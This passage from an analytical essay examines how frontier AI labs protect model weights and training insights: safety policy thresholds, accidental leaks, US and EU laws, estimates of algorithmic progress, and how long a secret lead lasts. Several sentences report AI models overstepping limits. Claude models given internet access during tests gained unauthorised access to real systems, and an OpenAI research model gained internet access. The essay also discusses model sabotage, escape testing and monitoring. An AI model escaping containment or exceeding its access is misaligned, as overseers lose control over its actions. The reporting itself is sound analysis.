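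That last category, sophisticated insiders, includes anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. The definition has no skill requirement, so it would cover an ordinary engineer with the right permissions. Critics have objected that it could also cover people outside the company. RAND puts an insider with real access in class OC3, alongside criminal syndicates, so ASL-3 is a lower standard than WSL3 in this respect.

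Anthropic widened the exclusion on 14 May 2025, eight days before it first applied ASL-3 to a model. It argued that few employees could steal the weights, and that someone who wanted to make a biological weapon would more likely trick the public model into helping. For AI research, it was more worried about sabotage by the model than about theft. Those arguments made sense for the dangers Anthropic had in mind, but they are much weaker if the danger is a rival getting an automated researcher, because a single theft would be enough.

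Anthropic lists ten controls on its weights, including limits on outbound data, a second person's approval for access, and hourly logins for powerful accounts. ai.rud.is reports that in August Anthropic redacted caveats to six of the ten without identifying which. Anthropic also said that no frontier developer can yet stop sophisticated insiders and states that use new attack methods. It expects the problem to get harder as it adds computing capacity at providers with uneven security, and as attackers get better AI. Its success against distillation could also make theft more attractive, since a rival that can't learn from a model's answers has more reason to steal the weights.

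Algorithmic insights get less attention. According to its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic made non-binding plans in October 2024 to control who could see its training techniques with several clearance levels, sweep for listening devices, and use fake weights to lure intruders. Until July 2026, the company promised to show its full risk reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises to show them in full to at least 200 people, explaining that some of the information was too sensitive for a growing company to share so widely.

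### When research counts as automated

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 of July, gives two ways for the company to reach its threshold for automated AI research. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, which requires that:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without much help from AI.
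- The new rate is also twice the fastest that Anthropic has seen without such help, over at least three generations of models.
- Automated research could plausibly explain much of the doubling.
- Further acceleration seems likely if the trend continues.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If compute and efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold in one year and 81-fold in two. Doubling researchers' productivity would usually raise the rate by less, because research also needs chips and time for experiments.

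The July revision clarified that the threshold isn't met when AI only keeps progress from slowing. For example, if progress would have slowed from ninefold to threefold a year without AI, and AI keeps it at ninefold, then AI has doubled the rate of progress (since 3² is 9), but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should detect the start of runaway self-improvement. It works less well as a trigger for security, because a thief who stole the model in this example would still get an assistant that doubles the pace of research.

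In August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than twofold. METR had read the private version of the Risk Report before judging that the July models might already have crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated from the private report's figures that progress was 1.97 times as fast, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

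On 10 November Anthropic told US securities regulators that it had now met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. This is consistent with its statement a day earlier that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't name the future models or give the expected speed-up. Anthropic also redacted forecasts for future models from METR's wider assessment, so outsiders can't check its conclusion.

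### What Anthropic promises at the threshold

For each threshold, Anthropic's policy has one column for what the company thinks the whole industry should do and another for what it plans to do itself. The two columns differ widely for automated research.

| Danger | Recommended for the whole industry | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | A strong argument that theft won't make catastrophe significantly more likely, even by users backed by top states; roughly WSL4 | Ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers |
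| Insiders | Controls that bind everyone, up to the chief executive | Logs of all critical AI development, which AI searches for suspicious behaviour by people and models |
| Misaligned models | Very strong evidence that models have no dangerous goals | Systematic tests of Claude's behaviour |
| Misuse through the product | Safeguards that even well-resourced groups can't reliably defeat | Internal testing that finds more ways around the safeguards than outside testers do |

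WSL4 also seems too low for the danger in the same row of the table. RAND designed WSL4 to stop the ordinary operations of leading states. A state that made an automated researcher one of its few top priorities would be an OC5 attacker, and stopping it would take WSL5. Anthropic partly allows for this by saying the right level depends on the strongest attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. Labs inside such a regime wouldn't have to treat each other as threats to their weights, but they would still have reason to want each other's insights, for which the policy sets no security level.

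Most security plans don't cover insiders who misuse a model they already have access to. Staff often use internal versions with fewer restrictions than the public one, so a chief executive or a senior engineer could use the lab's most capable system for harm without stealing anything. Anthropic therefore recommends rules on internal use, with compartments or monitoring that even those people can't get around. Anthropic's own plan would record such misuse but might not prevent it.

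Anthropic has made some progress. By April 2026 it had launched the ambitious security projects, and it reached the goal on internal testing on 6 October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). That goal concerned attempts to get help with chemical and biological weapons, so meeting it doesn't prevent theft. Complete logging looked further off in August, because monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters. Human checks are also weak. In February, most employees who used Claude's coding tool automatically approved its code changes and simple commands.

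The threshold could also lead to the first outside review of Anthropic's account of its security. Anthropic has promised that when a risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, and the public version omits important information, outside experts will review every section and publish their views. Anthropic can still say that no current model has crossed the threshold, because its determination rests on future models.

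### From commitments to recommendations

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy was much closer to a promise. The first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause development if its models became dangerous before suitable protections were ready. By 2025, the policy required security against theft by states if the rate of AI progress doubled. Version 3.0 turned that requirement into a recommendation for the industry and dropped the commitment to pause, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research institute GovAI. Anthropic kept the protections it already had.

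Anthropic gave two main reasons for the change. One was that a company that pauses alone may fall behind less careful competitors and lose its ability to do useful safety research. The other was that the old rule discouraged honesty, because staff would be under pressure to find that a model wasn't dangerous if declaring it dangerous would force the company to stop work. Defenders of the change add that no company could protect its weights from the most capable states within a year or two without slowing down almost as much as if it had paused.

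Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but came to view it more favourably. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and the old policy had an escape clause that let the company weaken its protections if competitors did not match them. They thought it better for Anthropic to admit this than to keep a promise it wouldn't follow. Still, they argue that dropping the commitment makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a costly and therefore credible warning to governments, while a worrying paragraph in a risk report is easy to ignore.

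Williams and Freund also write that some people feel misled because Anthropic had let them believe the commitment was firm. They add that eleven other companies have adopted similar policies and may now weaken theirs without adding anything in return, and that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. If Anthropic believes that only collective action will work, they argue, it should campaign harder for regulation. It could also have promised a minimum budget or number of staff for its safety goals without waiting for anyone else.

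The November determination offers some support to both sides. Anthropic declared the threshold met on the basis of a forecast, and it would have had a strong reason not to do so if the declaration had obliged it to reach state-proof security first. But the declaration didn't oblige it to reach that security at all. Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the next training run would be delayed briefly for security and alignment work, but the policy had not required a delay.

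Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model that crosses the threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. This fits differential use well, because a lab with a long lead is best placed to give up some of it for security. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can already make that argument. It will then wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Both promises require Anthropic to know a good deal about its competitors, which hide their best models for the same reasons it does. Neither promise applies when the evidence is unclear, as it usually will be.

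### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) defines two levels for AI that improves AI. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research, or if it makes a model generation's worth of progress possible in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) also has separate levels for substantial acceleration and full automation.

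| Company | What triggers stronger security | Security called for | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress at twice the normal rate, or models that could replace all its researchers | Roughly WSL4 | A recommendation for the industry |
| OpenAI | "High" | Layered defences, restricted access and outside audits, with no RAND level named | A company commitment that OpenAI may adjust if a rival releases a risky system without similar safeguards |
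| OpenAI | "Critical" | Not yet defined | OpenAI would halt development until it had defined suitable protections |
| Google DeepMind | AI progress well above its historical rate | WSL3 | A recommendation whose value depends on others adopting it |
| Google DeepMind | Models that could do the work of any Google team improving AI | WSL4 | The same |

Google DeepMind made its stronger measures depend on the rest of the industry before Anthropic did. It also named RAND levels for each threshold, which makes its targets easier to compare with outside estimates, but it hasn't shown that its systems meet them. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner pointed out that in the first version of its framework, in 2024, Google treated its existing security as level 0 on a scale of 0 to 4, even though he thought Google probably had the best security of any AI lab.

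OpenAI's commitment to halt at "Critical" looks stricter than anything in Anthropic's current policy. Anthropic abandoned this kind of rule because it gives a company an incentive to conclude that the threshold hasn't been reached. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so the 2025 wording may not last.

OpenAI gave a newer account of its practices in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), after a research model gained limited internet access and the company paused its most advanced training for 11 days. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test whether they can get out. It also requires a written, evidence-based argument for safety, and reviews each model before it moves from research to staff use and again before release.

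These measures mainly keep a model from escaping, though cutting off the internet also hinders spies. OpenAI needs 35 seconds to halt a job's output. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, about 44 gigabytes could leave in that time, which is only about 2% of a two-terabyte model's weights, but a page describing a training method would leave almost at once. The 35 seconds also start only when someone gives the order, and noticing a problem is harder. In 2026, Anthropic took two months to detect and report a mistake by one of its agents.

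### Accidental exposures

The exposures that became public in 2025 and 2026 mostly came from ordinary mistakes.

| When | What others could reach | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek's database of over a million log entries, including chats and secret keys | The database had no password |
| March to April 2025 | Unreleased xAI models and models adapted for SpaceX and Tesla | An employee put an access key in a public code repository |
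| March 2026 | Nearly 3,000 unpublished Anthropic files, including a draft announcement of Claude Mythos | Anthropic's publishing system made uploads public by default |
| March 2026 | About 512,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool | Someone packaged a debugging file with a public release |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, for about two weeks | Contractors at data suppliers found a key through a flaw in a data-collection platform |

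The security company Wiz found the database while looking at DeepSeek's public systems. The journalist Brian Krebs reported the xAI leak. GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for leaked keys, had warned the employee in early March, but the key still worked at the end of April. *Fortune* reported the draft about Mythos. In each case the outsiders who found the problem told the company, but someone else could have found it first and kept quiet.

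None of these exposures is known to have released a frontier model's weights. Limits on outbound data would have done little to prevent them. At 40 bytes a line, the Claude Code leak was about 20 megabytes. A lab that capped outbound data at 1% of the size of a two-terabyte model each year would still allow a thousand leaks of that size. The exposed code ran the tool around the model and didn't show how to train it, but competitors could read how Anthropic had built one of its most successful products.

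The April incident shows how much a lab's security depends on its suppliers. Anthropic contained the exposure within 90 minutes of learning about it and fixed the vulnerability the same day, but by then people outside the company had been able to use a model withheld from general release because of its hacking skills. A few weeks earlier, attackers had breached Mercor, which supplies training data to several leading labs, after someone tampered with an open-source tool it used. Meta paused its work with Mercor. Such suppliers know which skills a lab is trying to improve and how it asks people to judge its models' answers, so they hold some of the lab's insights but lack its security.

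Another failure also involved a test environment set up by outside contractors. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the contractors misconfigured it and gave Claude models internet access during tests, and the models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. Anthropic had removed the models' safeguards against hacking for the tests, so only the test environment contained the models.

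In Anthropic's longest lapse, its filters against biological weapons were off from May 2025 to April 2026 for everyone who rated answers for its suppliers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The same setting stopped the system from recording what the filters would have caught, according to ai.rud.is, so nothing looked wrong for 11 months. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no worrying misuse. A lab could lose its limits on outbound data in the same way if one setting disabled both the limits and the alarm. Regular tests that try to send dummy data out would catch this.

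### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a company can comply by describing modest protections accurately. This gives a cautious company a reason to promise less. Anthropic keeps its legal commitments in a document separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which remains voluntary.

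Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so if a foreign intelligence service stole a company's best model, the company might have nothing to report under that rule. In a June 2026 proposal for federal legislation, Anthropic (2026) defined an incident as any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights, even if no one is hurt.

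New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's law but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. From 2028 it will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in a US state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026). These audits could provide a regular outside check, which no lab has yet published. They will reveal more about security if auditors test the defences instead of only comparing a company's paperwork with its framework.

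The European Union's AI Act asks for more, requiring adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the physical infrastructure they run on. A code of practice from July 2025, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, explains how a company can comply. The company must decide which attackers it intends to stop, and these must at least include insiders and outside groups without state backing. It must then limit access to unreleased weights, check the background of people who could reach them, and have outsiders test its defences. The code also covers models that try to copy themselves out. A company must report a serious breach, including exfiltration of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days, whether or not anyone has been hurt. The code doesn't require protection against states, so ASL-3 could satisfy much of it, though a company might find it hard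 to justify leaving so many insiders off the list of attackers it tries to stop.

None of these laws sets a standard for protecting algorithmic insights. Background checks and better network security protect them incidentally, and SB 53 lets companies leave trade secrets out of what they publish. But if a lab discovered that a spy had taken its best training method, the state laws would not require it to tell a regulator if nobody had been harmed. The European code would probably require it to report the theft only if it was part of a serious breach involving the model. Governments therefore have no reliable count of stolen insights, and a lab can't learn much from what has happened to others about how long its own insights are likely to stay secret.

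## How long a secret lead lasts

Even if a lab stopped every theft, kept every researcher, published nothing and sold nothing, its lead would end when another lab made the same discovery. The value of perfect secrecy therefore depends on how much an insight is worth while only one lab has it, and on how soon another lab finds it. More valuable insights don't always stay exclusive for longer. A method that halves the cost of training may occur to three other labs within a month, while a minor trick may stay exclusive for years because nobody else is looking for it.

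### Measuring insights in computing power

Researchers usually measure a better method by the computing power it saves. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with scores for predicting text from Wikipedia or from an older set of news articles. They then fitted a formula that relates each model's errors to its size, its amount of training data and its release date. When a newer model needed less compute to make as few errors as an older one, they credited the saving to better methods. The estimate covers only the main training run, not later steps such as training on human feedback.

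Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, asked whether leading developers have methods that their competitors lack. They used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They assumed that a model's score depends on its training compute, when it came out, who made it, and a remainder particular to that model. In symbols,

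ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log c + δ + ν + ε.

Here y is the share of questions the model gets right, corrected for guessing, and c is its training compute. The term δ is the same for all models released in the same period, so it captures methods that everyone had. The term ν is the same for all models from one developer, so it captures that developer's lasting advantage over small developers. The term ε is the remainder.

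The estimate of β is 0.79, which allows any other term to be converted into compute. A developer with advantage ν does as well as a small developer with 10^(ν/β) times the compute. DeepSeek's ν of 0.28 is equivalent to about 2.3 times the compute, and Microsoft's ν of 1.41 is equivalent to about 60 times.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of the performance of the top models to compute. Developers' own methods mattered more for smaller models, where some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others to reach the same score.

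The 61-fold gap probably overstates how much secret methods are worth. Nvidia, which has the largest factor, made one of its most efficient small models by cutting down a larger one and training the result on the larger model's outputs. The calculation leaves out the compute used for the larger model. Microsoft trained many of its small models on text that other companies' models had written. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic, about 10 and 9, are so imprecise that these companies may have no advantage.

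### How both studies can hold

The two studies agree closely on how fast shared methods improved, although it seems odd that compute explains nearly all the performance of the best models if better methods halve the compute needed every eight months. Mertens and colleagues found that matching a late-2024 score with early-2023 methods would have taken 7.5 times as much compute. The midpoints of those periods are about 19 months apart, so the compute needed halved roughly every seven months.

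Compute simply grew much faster. If compute grows by a factor C while methods become E times as efficient, compute's share of the total gain is

log C / (log C + log E).

Training compute grew about 5,000-fold from Llama 2 70B, the best early model in the data, to GPT-4.5, the best late one. With C = 5,000 and E = 7.5, compute's share is 81%.

The 5,000-fold figure is too high for the frontier, because OpenAI released GPT-4 four months before Llama 2 came out. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that GPT-4's training used 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. Starting from GPT-4, compute grew only about 190-fold, and its share falls to 72%. Over the longer run, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute grows about fivefold a year. Compared with the 2.8-fold gain from better methods that Ho and colleagues found, that gives compute a 61%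 share. Compute still contributes more than methods do, but a lab would lose a great deal by giving its methods away.

The regression also can't measure the value of a short lead, because ν is fixed for the whole period and captures only advantages that lasted. If one lab had a secret for six months before everyone else adopted it, most of the benefit would appear as shared progress or in the remainder. The remainder is large, and among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Some of that spread reflects specialised training or chance, but it suggests that labs often can't repeat their own best results, which would make a stolen recipe less reliable too.

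How much an insight saves can also depend on how much compute its owner has. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed well-known improvements from small models one at a time and measured the effect. Nearly all of these improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the changes cut compute by a factor of 7.9, while multiplying their separate effects would have predicted 21.7. A thief who already has several good tricks may therefore gain less from another than its inventor did.

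The transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design, by contrast, grew with scale. In the same experiments it needed 6.3 times less compute at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times less at thirty times that scale. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that the transformer and the 2022 finding about balancing model size against data account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that this extrapolation spans about five orders of magnitude. If the pattern holds, a rival with a huge cluster gains far more from a stolen architecture than a small company does, and a lab that tests only small models might overlook its most valuable insight.

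Much of the measured progress may also come from better training data. This would help a lab guard its lead, because large datasets are harder to steal. A training set of 15 trillion tokens, at four bytes each, takes up 60 terabytes, thirty times as much as a two-terabyte model. But the methods for producing good data are short enough to explain in a conversation.

### What data to early 2025 may miss

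Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, such as o1, because they had no figures for the compute these models use while answering. When they added the models back, scale explained less of the progress at the frontier, though compute remained the largest factor. They also relied on outsiders' guesses at the training compute of the biggest commercial models, but dropping those models didn't change the main result.

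The leading models are now reasoning models. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the best models have improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. Epoch AI also notes, in an essay on software progress, that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Both observations suggest that methods, especially those applied after the main training run, matter more now than they did in the period the data covers. Labs say little about those methods, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the improvement comes from secrets.

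### What six months is worth

If the compute needed halves every H months, a lab whose methods are L months behind needs

V = 2^(L/H)

times the leader's compute to build an equally good model. At the historical rate, with L at 6 and H at 8, V is 2^0.75, or about 1.7. A training run that costs the leader $1 billion would cost the follower about $1.7 billion.

If algorithmic progress runs twice as fast, H falls to four months, and the same six-month delay multiplies the compute a follower needs by 2^1.5, or about 2.8, raising its bill to $2.8 billion. Acceleration therefore makes each month of secrecy more valuable and the delay harder to overcome with more chips. When compute grows fivefold a year, a follower needs about four months of growth to make up a factor of 1.7, but nearly eight to make up 2.8.

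Six months of a lab's progress contains many insights, so keeping any one of them secret is worth less than the full six months. The rate is also very uncertain, as the table shows. *The Price of Progress* (2025) derives its estimate from falling prices for using models, after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models that reached the same ability with different amounts of compute. Its median estimate is about tenfold a year, but individual estimates range from 2-fold to 400-fold, and the paper calls this method quite unreliable.

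| Estimate | Yearly saving in compute | Value of a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end | 2× | 1.4× |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8× | 1.7× |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | 1.7× |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, high end | 6× | 2.4× |
| Ho and colleagues' rate, doubled | 8× | 2.8× |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 3.2× |
| Epoch AI, high end of its 80% range | 50× | 7.1× |

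A rich rival could buy enough chips to make up for a factor of 1.4, but it would struggle to make up for a factor of 7, because it would need several times as many chips as the leader has.

A lead might also grow by itself if AI research keeps speeding up AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether that could continue with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. For it to continue, both the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of research it does per unit of compute (its efficiency) must improve quickly enough. Tadepalli expresses each as a return that has to exceed 1. The estimated return is 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, the latter with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

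Progress kept accelerating in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. If that happens, a six-month lead could compound, as Dean assumed in his 2025 forecast. In the other simulations the growth rate eventually stopped rising, and a lead would be worth much less. Which outcome occurs depends most on the rate of efficiency progress, and the estimates in the table disagree about that rate. The model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, which could hold progress back even if both returns exceed 1.

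### How far behind the followers are

Nobody publishes how long individual insights stay exclusive, so the nearest available measure is the gap between finished models. On Epoch AI's index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

Government testers have found similar gaps. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' hacking skills and reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the gap between open-weight and closed models had narrowed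 to 4 to 7 months, from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

| Tester | Models behind | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | General | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
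| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds a smaller gap, concluding that the distance between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". The choice of test probably explains much of the disagreement. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 99.5 on one set of school competition problems. On a private software test that no developer could have trained for, the scores were 41.7 and 80.1. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

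A gap of a few months can mean a large difference in ability when the leaders are moving quickly. Epoch AI measured the four-month gap for open-weight models as eight points on its index, which it compared to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart.

The gap may now be widening. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind as export controls and the crackdown on distillation take effect.

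These figures don't measure what perfect secrecy would achieve. They start when the leading model goes on sale, so they exclude any time the lab spent using it internally before then. Distillation has probably narrowed the gaps, while a shortage of chips has widened them. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai's former name) combined.

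At the rate Ho and colleagues found, better methods would take 27 months to make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Chinese companies have been catching up much faster than that. One explanation is that copying an ability takes less compute than reaching it first. MIRI, a research institute that worries about AI catastrophe, estimates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* that the compute needed to match a level another model has already reached halves about every two months. At that rate, a follower would make up for a tenfold shortage in just under seven months, close to the average gap Epoch AI measured. The match may be a coincidence, since the estimate rests on subjective weights and spending is only a rough guide to training compute. But it fits with the many ways a follower can learn from a product on sale.

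American labs have much smaller leads over one another. On 5 February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, and Google followed with Gemini 3.1 Pro two weeks later. All three score between 155 and 157 on Epoch AI's index, too close together to rank. A lab might be able to keep a capability from foreign governments for half a year, but it may have only weeks before its American competitors have it too.

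### How soon others find the same thing

The race to build reasoning models shows that the apparent length of a lead depends on when you start counting. OpenAI released the first versions of o1 on 12 September 2024 and the full version in December. DeepSeek's R1 paper is dated 22 January 2025, a little over four months after the first release and nearly seven weeks after the full one. But *Reuters* had reported in November 2023 that OpenAI was making progress on a project called Q*, from which o1 later grew. Counted from that report, the lead was about 14 months. Most of that time passed before anyone outside OpenAI could study a product, and competitors learned from the release which approach worked.

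Two labs may also find the same thing at almost the same time. Suppose they use similar models and both work on a famous open problem in mathematics. If one finishes a day before the other and keeps its proof secret, its lead lasts only a day, and both labs may then keep the same result secret without knowing that the other has it.

Labs are most likely to make the same discovery at about the same time when the problem is famous, because they all have a reason to work on it. Competitors may not find a surprising training method until much later, because they don't know to look for it.

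The British intelligence agency GCHQ had public-key cryptography to itself for several years. This technique lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key, and it now protects most internet traffic. James Ellis showed in 1970 that it was possible in principle, and his colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical methods in 1973 and 1974. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in the United States in 1976, along with a method like Williamson's. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described a method like Cocks's in 1977.

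GCHQ's work on public-key cryptography stayed secret until 1997, but its lead had ended two decades earlier. Near-perfect secrecy gave GCHQ a lead of about six years on the idea, four on Cocks's method and two on Williamson's. GCHQ also made little use of the lead, partly because the calculations were demanding for the computers of the time.

Few people outside governments studied cryptography in the early 1970s, while thousands of researchers and far more AI agents now work on AI. More searchers will, on average, find an insight much sooner. Suppose one lab would need three years on average to find an insight, with the same chance of finding it each month. If six such labs search independently, the first will find it after six months on average. Labs that use similar models trained on similar text may also try the same ideas in the same order, which makes them more likely to find it at about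 the same time.

AI speeds up the followers as well as the leader. If every lab's research doubles in pace, rediscovery takes three months instead of six, and H falls from eight months to four. The lead is still worth 2^(3/4), or 1.7 times the compute. The 2.8 figure applies only if rediscovery still takes six months, for example because the leader keeps its best research model to itself.

If AI doubles the speed of research at both the lab and its rivals, the lab's lead is still worth the same amount of compute but lasts half as long. This hurts protective work more than profits, because some protective work can't go twice as fast. For example, if users take four months to install a repair, a six-month lead gives them enough time, but not once it shrinks to three months.

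Publishing a software fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for six releases, at about $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. Because the model is free to download, anyone could have done the same. For a flaw in open-source software, the useful lead may therefore end when the developers publish the fix, even if users don't have it yet.

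### What stolen knowledge is worth to the recipient

A rival that gets an insight early still has to apply it. The best measurement of how much this matters comes from East Germany, whose foreign intelligence service ran a large industrial espionage programme against the West. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), the economists Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson used the service's surviving database, which logged more than 150,000 pieces of scientific and technical information from informants between 1970 and 1989.

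Glitz and Meyersson used each entry's keywords to assign it to an industry, then compared the flow of information into each industry with later changes in its productivity gap with West Germany. They measured total factor productivity, the output an industry gets from a given amount of labour and equipment. The gap narrowed more in industries that received more information, as it should have if espionage worked. They estimate that without espionage the average gap at the end of the Cold War would have been 6.3 percentage points larger.

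That is a modest gain for twenty years of spying, and East German industry was still far behind when the Berlin Wall fell. Its chip industry shows why. In 1988 the state company Carl Zeiss Jena presented a one-megabit memory chip to the country's leader, after years of work that drew on Western technology. Japanese companies were already making such chips in large numbers, which East Germany never managed to do. Western export controls had kept it from buying much of the equipment it needed.

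Glitz and Meyersson also found that most of the benefit of espionage came from relatively few high-quality pieces of information, which favours putting the strictest protection around a lab's best insights. Espionage helped most in industries that were already close to the West German level. If the same pattern holds for AI, the rival with the most to gain from a stolen training method is a capable lab a few months behind, with its own engineers and a large cluster. Such a lab is also the most likely to find the method on its own, so secrecy denies it a large benefit, but only for a short time.

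The East German figure is probably a low estimate of what espionage would be worth in AI. A factory needed new machines and materials before it could use a stolen design, and managers in a planned economy had little reason to hurry. A well-equipped AI lab could test a stolen method within days and use it in its next training run. The followers' own AI, which also speeds up rediscovery, shortens this work further because it can turn a rough description into code and try many versions of it.

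## Attempts to use a capability selectively, and objections to secrecy

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders and withheld it from the public. The model could find and exploit software flaws much better than Anthropic's other models. No other lab has tried selective use so openly, so the episode is a good test of what a short lead can achieve.

### What defenders did with Claude Mythos

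On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to the model so they could repair important software. Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation were among the first partners, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026). At the launch, Anthropic described several flaws that maintainers had already repaired. For many others it published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details. The hash does not reveal the flaw, but once a repair is released, Anthropic can publish the details and anyone can check that they match the hash.

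After a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Anthropic has an interest in reporting impressive figures, but AISI also found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks.

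Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. The table shows progress as of 22 May.

| Stage | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| The model flagged | 6,202 |
| People checked | 1,752 |
| People confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers repaired | 75 |

The numbers fall because people do most of the checking and repairing. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Based on the share that people confirmed, Anthropic expected the scan to yield nearly 3,900 real, serious flaws. If maintainers repaired only 75 every six weeks, they would need about six years to repair them all. The actual pace was probably faster, since many reports were recent and some projects make repairs without announcing them. Companies also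 fix their own code faster. Customers of Anthropic's security tool patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a weaker model that was already on sale.

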